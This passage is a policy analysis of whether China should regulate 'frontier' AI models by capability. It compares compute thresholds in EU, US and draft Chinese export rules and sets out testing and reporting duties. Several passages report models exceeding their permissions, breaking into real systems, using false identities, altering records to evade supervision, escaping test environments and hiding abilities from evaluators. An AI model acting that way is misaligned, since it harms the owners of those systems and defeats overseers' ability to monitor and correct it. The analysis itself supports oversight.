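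None of these companies acts under a Chinese rule that sets a capability threshold. Their reasons for holding back weights differ and may include preventing harm, protecting paid API business or satisfying officials. Zhipu's pledge in Seoul also covered its most capable models, but DeepSeek's tiers are much more specific about what happens to a model that is too dangerous to release openly.

### Whose models count as 前沿模型?

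Xinhua used 前沿模型 ("frontier models") in the headline of its review of AI news for September 2026, and the examples of capability and danger that followed were American. They included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could find and exploit unknown security flaws, and an Anthropic model that entered another organisation's computers without permission during a cyber test. Xinhua also reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed the company's safety and alignment standards. Alibaba's planned 大模型 ("large model") appeared in a separate section on computing and industry.

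A reader of that article could easily take 前沿模型 to mean American models. The choice of news probably explains much of this, since American companies had disclosed more dangerous incidents that month, while the main Chinese item was about chips, model size and data centres. Xinhua never says that a Chinese model cannot belong to the category.

Hu's article is less tied to American examples. It first appeared in Xinhua Daily Telegraph, a newspaper published by Xinhua, and Legal Daily reprinted it on 28 October. Hu writes that 部分前沿模型 ("some frontier models") had gone beyond their assigned tasks in tests, entered real systems, used false identities and altered records to avoid supervision. She names no model or company.

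CAICT ran its own tests to reproduce the behaviour and found that, under certain conditions, some frontier models exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems. Hu doesn't say which country the models came from, but she writes that Chinese industry is exploring ways to test the safety of 前沿模型. The category therefore includes systems, regardless of who built them, that Chinese organisations need to examine.

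She says the incidents don't show that AI is generally out of control or conscious, and that some tests switched off protections that ordinary products have. But she thinks safeguards have fallen behind models' abilities, partly because a written instruction not to go online is a poor substitute for cutting the network connection.

Her recommendations matter more for Chinese regulation than her choice of term. She calls for grading by 模型能力与潜在危害 ("model capability and potential harm") throughout development, testing, deployment and operation, which would cover models before any public service existed. She wants stronger independent testing of highly autonomous models before release, and says developers should repeat their assessments after a major update or when a model gets new tools or wider permissions. She also wants clear responsibility for high-risk training and tests. These are one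 researcher's opinions, but she works at an institute under MIIT, and two state newspapers printed her proposal.

The Global Times applies the term directly to Chinese companies. In her English article of 8 December, Ma writes that MiniMax, DeepSeek and others are delaying the release of "their frontier models' parameters". Liu Wei, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, tells her that Chinese companies are adopting "stricter release thresholds for frontier systems" without abandoning open source.

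The article also has a political purpose. Ma presents restrictions by Chinese companies as evidence of responsibility and criticises those who "hype" the risks of Chinese open-source models. Calling the models "frontier" suits both points, because it credits Chinese developers with leading technology and with the caution it requires. The article is in English, so it is weaker evidence of how officials use 前沿模型 in Chinese.

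The Chinese business press was also starting to apply the term to domestic models. Cheng ends her article on DeepSeek with a heading about leading companies putting gates on 前沿模型, and plainly includes DeepSeek among those companies. DeepSeek uses the term less consistently. The opening passage of its policy links the risks of frontier general-purpose models to those its team may face, but the 前沿参考集 ("frontier reference set") that separates L2 from L3 consists of leading closed models from other companies. An L2 model from DeepSeek is therefore subject to a policy on frontier risk even though, by definition, it has not reached the frontier in the relevant risk area.

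## What a capability-based frontier category would change

DeepSeek's tiers and the Shanghai red lines bind only the companies that adopt them. If China turned something similar into law, little would change for most of the companies behind its 1,245 filed services. The new duties would apply to a small number of very capable models, including some that their developers never offer to the public. Three hypothetical cases illustrate where the duties would apply.

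The small chatbot comes from a company in Chengdu and is open to anyone in China. It runs on the company's own model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

The private model belongs to a leading laboratory in Shenzhen. It took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, ranks among the world's ten most capable models and can break into a well-defended network without help. Only the laboratory's engineers use it.

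In the third case, the Shenzhen laboratory posts the same model's weights for anyone to download, but runs no chatbot or API.

### The three cases under four rules

Under the Interim Measures, the Chengdu company has to file its chatbot. The private model falls under the exemption for research and internal use. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that filing can extend to some products meant only for businesses, so officials may read "public" fairly broadly. But a model with no outside users would still be exempt.

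The released weights are harder to classify. Weights on a download site aren't obviously a service to the public, so the laboratory probably would not have to file them, although this is an inference from the rules' wording, not an official ruling.

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the EU's "systemic risk" class covers general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The AI Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training passes 10^25 operations, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold. The provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

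The Act also applies only to models placed on the EU market. The private model exceeds the compute threshold, but nobody has placed it on that market, so its developer has no duties under the Act. The released weights would count as placed on the market even if the download were free, as long as the release was part of a commercial activity that reached the EU. The Act relaxes some duties for open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. The small chatbot's model, at about 6 × 10^23 operations, would have only the ordinary duties of a general-purpose model, such as documentation, and only if the company offered it in the EU.

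California's law, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and revenue test. The Shenzhen model took half that many operations, so neither law covers any version of it. If it had taken 2 × 10^26 operations, California's law would in principle have covered even the private version, because large developers must also manage catastrophic risks from internal use. That duty would be harder to enforce against a laboratory with no business in California.

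Suppose the capability threshold for extra duties is the ability to break into a well-defended network unaided. The Shenzhen model meets that threshold wherever it runs and whoever uses it, while the Chengdu model almost certainly doesn't.

| Rule | Small public chatbot | Private model | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Must file | Exempt | Developer probably need not file |
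| EU, 10^25 operations | Ordinary duties, if offered in the EU | Over the figure but not on the EU market | Systemic-risk duties, if available in the EU |
| California and New York, 10^26 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Capability threshold | No extra duties | Extra duties during development | Extra duties before release |

The first and last rows are almost opposites. A Chinese capability threshold could therefore supplement filing but not replace it. The Chengdu chatbot can still spread false or illegal content to a large audience, and a test of hacking skill would not reduce that risk.

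### Estimating training compute

Developers seldom publish the number of operations they used, but outsiders can estimate it from two other figures:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each training token. About two, a multiplication and an addition, occur when the model makes its prediction, and about four more occur when the training process works backwards to adjust the parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation includes only the parameters active for each token.

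DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a convenient historical example because DeepSeek published both figures. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active on each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Using the total of 671 billion parameters would give a result 18 times too high and wrongly put V3 over the EU threshold.

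For 2026 models, the best-known figure is usually the total number of parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, according to Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine 南风窗. That total isn't enough to estimate training compute, so the range below uses assumed inputs, not DeepSeek's own. If between 40 and 90 billion parameters are active and the model learned from 15 to 35 trillion tokens, the formula gives between 3.6 × 10^24 and 1.9 × 10^25 operations. V4-Pro could then be on either side of the EU threshold. On these assumptions, it would need at least five times as much training compute to reach 10^26, though the formula leaves out reinforcement learning, which could add a good deal.

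If the estimate is roughly right, California's figure would not cover V4-Pro, which Rong also places among the world's ten best models.

Older results show the same gap between compute and capability. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Even if that had doubled the total compute, R1 would have stayed under the EU figure of 10^25 operations, yet it had the best CyBench score in Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7b, with 7.6 billion parameters and about 18 trillion training tokens, took roughly 8 × 10^23 operations to train, a twelfth of the EU figure. A regulator who looked only at compute would never have tested it, yet it beat the human experts on hazardous biology questions.

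Conversely, a developer could use 10^26 operations to train a model after removing dangerous biology from its training data, and the model might be large and expensive but fairly harmless in that area.

Training compute also doesn't measure what happens after training. A trained model often performs better if it can reason for longer or make many attempts, and the compute this uses isn't counted in its training total. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of existing compute rules, found that they all apply on the basis of training and that none attaches a duty to running the trained model. It concludes that training thresholds remain useful as a pre-screen but don't provide a way to govern models after training.

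### China's own threshold, for exports

Chinese officials have written a threshold of this kind in export control. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted technology exports. Comments closed on 15 November. Until the revised list takes effect, exporters must register relevant transfers under the two ministries' *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026).

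As Rong describes the draft, the core technology of a large model is restricted if it meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capability is at a world-leading level, meaning the global top ten

The first condition uses the American figure. The third ranks a model against others, much like the British government's 2023 definition of frontier AI. The draft therefore contains most of a frontier category under the name 大模型 ("large model").

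Models will not meet the three conditions at the same time. A 2-trillion-parameter model with the same share of active parameters as V3 would have about 110 billion active. It would need about 150 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, ten times as many as V3 used. Chinese mixture-of-experts models will therefore usually qualify for the list by size long before they qualify by compute. Rong names Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as models above 2 trillion parameters. V4-Pro is below that size but qualifies by rank.

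The draft also sets numerical thresholds for agents. It restricts planning technology that can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing the task and a 90% success rate on the steps. It also restricts technology that lets an agent choose among at least 200 outside tools with at least 90% accuracy. These thresholds measure general competence and are a poor guide to danger. A good office assistant might meet them, while a hacking agent with a dozen specialised tools would not meet the one for tools.

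Two other entries do concern dangerous abilities. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. In Xinhua's report of 16 October, the commerce ministry's spokesperson says that non-state actors could use such technology against critical infrastructure, and that the controls should keep AI under human control.

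All of these conditions apply only when technology leaves China, so the draft would not affect the private model in Shenzhen unless the laboratory transferred it, licensed it for use abroad or came under foreign control. Rong connects the controls to the case of Manus, an AI agent whose developer moved from China to Singapore and agreed to a takeover by Meta before Beijing blocked the deal. The controls are plainly meant to keep ownership of valuable technology in China as well as to promote safety.

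The draft leaves technology that is already open source outside the controls, but it counts making a restricted model open source for the first time as an export. That export qualifies for an automatic licence, which the ministry says will come almost as soon as a company reports the release. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered before going ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing. So Chinese laboratories apparently now tell a ministry before they publish the weights of a leading model, although an automatic licence involves no test of what the model can do.

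A company may offer a restricted model to foreigners through an API, an app or a website without an export licence, but installing it on a foreign customer's servers counts as an export. DeepSeek draws a similar line because of what someone might do with the weights, while the ministries mainly ask whether the technology has crossed the border.

### When duties would begin, and what officials would test

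No Chinese ministry has proposed a frontier law, so its effects can only be inferred. A plausible design would keep the filing requirement and add two stages. In the first, a developer would have to test a model for dangerous capabilities if its training compute exceeded a threshold or it ranked near the top. If the tests found such a capability, the developer would face heavier duties in the second stage, such as stronger security, limits on release or a halt.

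Under this design, duties would begin much earlier. A company now files when it has a finished product to launch, but the Shenzhen laboratory could use a compute figure to notify the regulator before training started. It would test the model at intervals during training and again before its engineers began using it. The EU takes a similar approach to models that will reach its market. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary text that helps providers comply with the AI Act, commits signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, before it goes on sale.

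The tests would also change, from measuring how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to measuring what a model can do once its refusals are removed. Testers would need separate exercises for cyberattack, biology, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, and would have to check whether the model had noticed it was being tested.

Covering internal use would be the largest extension and the hardest to enforce. A private model leaves no public trace, so inspectors would depend heavily on what the laboratory declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of technical checks on AI computing, points out that existing regimes cannot independently verify reported training compute or confirm that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. A developer could also split training between several companies or copy a stronger model's abilities into a smaller one. Chinese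 officials could ask data centres and cloud providers for records. The same study describes reporting by cloud providers as feasible, although nobody has tested how accurate it would be if companies tried to cheat.

Nobody can recall copies of open weights after they are published, so a frontier law would probably put its most careful check at publication. The draft export rules would grant an automatic licence at that same point. The two could coexist if the safety test came first and only models that passed received the licence. Otherwise the commerce ministry could approve a release in a day while another agency was still testing the model.

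Incident reporting would need a broader definition of an incident. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger. China already has reporting rules for cybersecurity incidents, which would presumably apply if the Shenzhen model broke into somebody else's system. They fit less well if the model escaped its test environment and engineers stopped it before it did any damage, or if it hid its abilities from an evaluator. A frontier law could require developers to report these cases too. Those reports would also give Chinese officials specific information to share through the new US–China channel for AI incidents.

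### How many firms, and which agencies

A capability-based category would cover far fewer companies than filing, which has involved hundreds. Rijo cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted 33 publicly disclosed models worldwide trained with at least 10^25 operations in June 2025, from 12 developers. Far fewer had reached 10^26. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists seven leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. With ByteDance and a few state-backed laboratories, a Chinese category might start with around ten.

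The number of models covered would also depend on the trigger. A top-ten rule can never cover more than ten models, however many become dangerous, whereas a fixed compute threshold covers more every year as training runs grow.

No single Chinese agency has all the skills this would take. The division of labour below is a guess based on what each body does now.

| Task | Likely body | Skill it would need |
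|---|---|---|
| Checking declared compute | MIIT, with data centres | Auditing training records and chip use |
| Testing for cyberattack | CAC's technical centres and the public security ministry | Running agents against realistic networks |
| Testing for biological and chemical risks | Science and health authorities | Laboratory expertise and secure handling of results |
| Testing for loss of control | Institutes such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Detecting deception and awareness of tests |
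| Reviewing open-weight releases | The commerce ministry with one of the testing bodies | Judging what a release adds to existing risk |

CAC has the most experience testing models before launch, but mostly for political and other content. CAICT, the institute under MIIT, has already reproduced cases of models exceeding their permissions. The commerce ministry is now collecting registrations from the relevant developers, though it has no obvious expertise in biology or network security.

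Yuyuan Tantian argues that research institutes and government departments can test top models, because testing a model doesn't require training it again, which may take tens of thousands of specialised chips. This is right about computing power, but skilled testers are probably scarcer, and a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

### The case for a frontier category

MiniMax's M4 is the best Chinese evidence in favour of a capability-based category, because it put MiniMax's systems at risk before release. The Interim Measures would not have required MiniMax to tell a regulator. MiniMax seems to have handled the problem responsibly, but another developer might keep quiet, particularly if it would lose its place in the market by delaying release.

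A frontier category could also help CAC use its staff better. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was struggling with the number of filings and considering sorting models by risk, so that only high-risk ones would go through the demanding procedure. CAC had relaxed its security assessments for data exports that spring, partly because it couldn't keep up with those either. The number of filed services has since grown more than sixfold. Lighter checks for a regional legal assistant could free people to examine a model like M4, although CAC's content specialists could not simply switch to testing whether models could help build biological weapons.

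The ministries would also have existing work to build on. The commerce ministry says it consulted research institutions, industry bodies and leading companies in advance about the export criteria. Because of those criteria, companies already have to consider how large their models are and where they rank. The remaining step is to attach a safety duty to those facts, which is a more political than technical decision.

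### Objections and replies

Tests for dangerous capabilities are still immature. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that favours strong controls, doubts that tests can be the main trigger, because tests for known dangers miss unknown ones. A Chinese developer could fairly object to halting an expensive project over a result that a different test might contradict.

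The best reply is to make less depend on a poor test. Compute or rank can determine who must test, an alarming score can prompt experts to look more closely, and a halt can be reserved for cases where several kinds of evidence agree. The white paper suggests using test results to recalibrate the compute figure over time. As with the Shanghai thresholds, this works better for a duty to test and report than for a halt.

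Thresholds also become outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, so a fixed figure gradually covers more models, while better algorithms allow some dangerous ones to stay below it. In Huxiu's *GPT-5.6与Mythos5，第一代白宫“许可”的模型* (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, similarly says that rules for individual models may soon be out of date because laboratories constantly release new ones.

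Officials can revise figures, and the commerce ministry promises to do so for its export list in a question-and-answer text that appears in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). The ministry promises to remove technology that is no longer advanced, which makes sense if the aim is to protect a national lead. Removing models for that reason would be a mistake in a safety rule, because a model that can break into hospital computer systems can still do so after better models have appeared.

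A rank test has the same weakness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of leading developers, defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. It also concedes that some systems might be dangerous in one area despite poor scores on general benchmarks. A Chinese law could use rank to decide which new models to test first, and keep any model with a proven dangerous capability in the category until defences improve. That would answer most of the objection about ageing, but it would make the rule more complicated.

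Leading firms would bear nearly all of the burden. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that this is an advantage of a compute trigger, because only a few companies can carry out such large training runs, and only once or twice a year. Testing itself probably costs little compared with training. Delay costs developers more, because they earn much of their return in the months after launch, before competitors catch up.

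Regulating models by capability can go badly when companies have no clear standard to plan around, as happened in the US in June 2026. According to Huxiu, the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it had to shut both off for everyone. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. Ball recommended independent auditors accredited by the government, with some protection from liability for companies that pass. A Chinese law with published tests and a fixed deadline for the regulator's answer would avoid much of the uncertainty. But Chinese developers would have reason to doubt the deadline, since filing has already drifted from notification towards approval.

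The burden would be heaviest for companies that rely on open weights. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) found in *Beyond DeepSeek* that government support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models but was not guaranteed to continue. Developers might see a strict release test as the end of that support. DeepSeek's tiers partly address this concern because they keep open release as the norm.

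Another worry is that if a Chinese regulator certified that a model could carry out serious cyberattacks, American officials could cite the finding to justify tighter chip controls or a ban on the developer's products. This is an inference about incentives, since no Chinese official in the sources discussed here gives it as a reason for avoiding a frontier category. The inference is reasonable because an official finding would be harder to dismiss than a newspaper report.

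But silence doesn't protect Chinese companies very much. CNAS has already assessed the seven leading developers and concluded that their systems "can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations". It urges readers to judge risk by what Chinese systems can do, not just by how far behind they are, and its recommendations begin with the US Commerce Department. Foreign researchers can download open-weight models and test them whether or not Beijing approves. A regulator could keep detailed scores confidential, as CAC does with filings. This would reduce companies' exposure, but outsiders couldn't check whether the regulatory system worked.

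The remaining objection is that filing and risk grading are enough, because a model harms people through some application. Officials already test public services before launch, TC260's draft standard would grade other applications, and ethics committees review projects before they go ahead. Existing cybersecurity law applies to whoever breaks into a network, with or without AI. On this view, another category would add paperwork and a new dispute between ministries over who runs it.

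This argument is persuasive for the Chengdu chatbot and for most of the products that Chinese companies sell. It doesn't fit the private model in Shenzhen, which has no public service to file and may have no defined application to grade. Its ethics committee would normally be the laboratory's own. Cybersecurity law would apply only after the model had broken into something, which is too late to prevent the break-in.

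Defenders of the present system could reply that a few dozen private models are better handled informally, through confidential meetings between officials and laboratories. That may well happen in China, and it could be quicker than a statute, but officials would need to know which laboratories to contact. A short duty to notify, covering perhaps ten developers and requiring no licence, would give them that information and leave the harder questions about red lines and halts until the tests are better.
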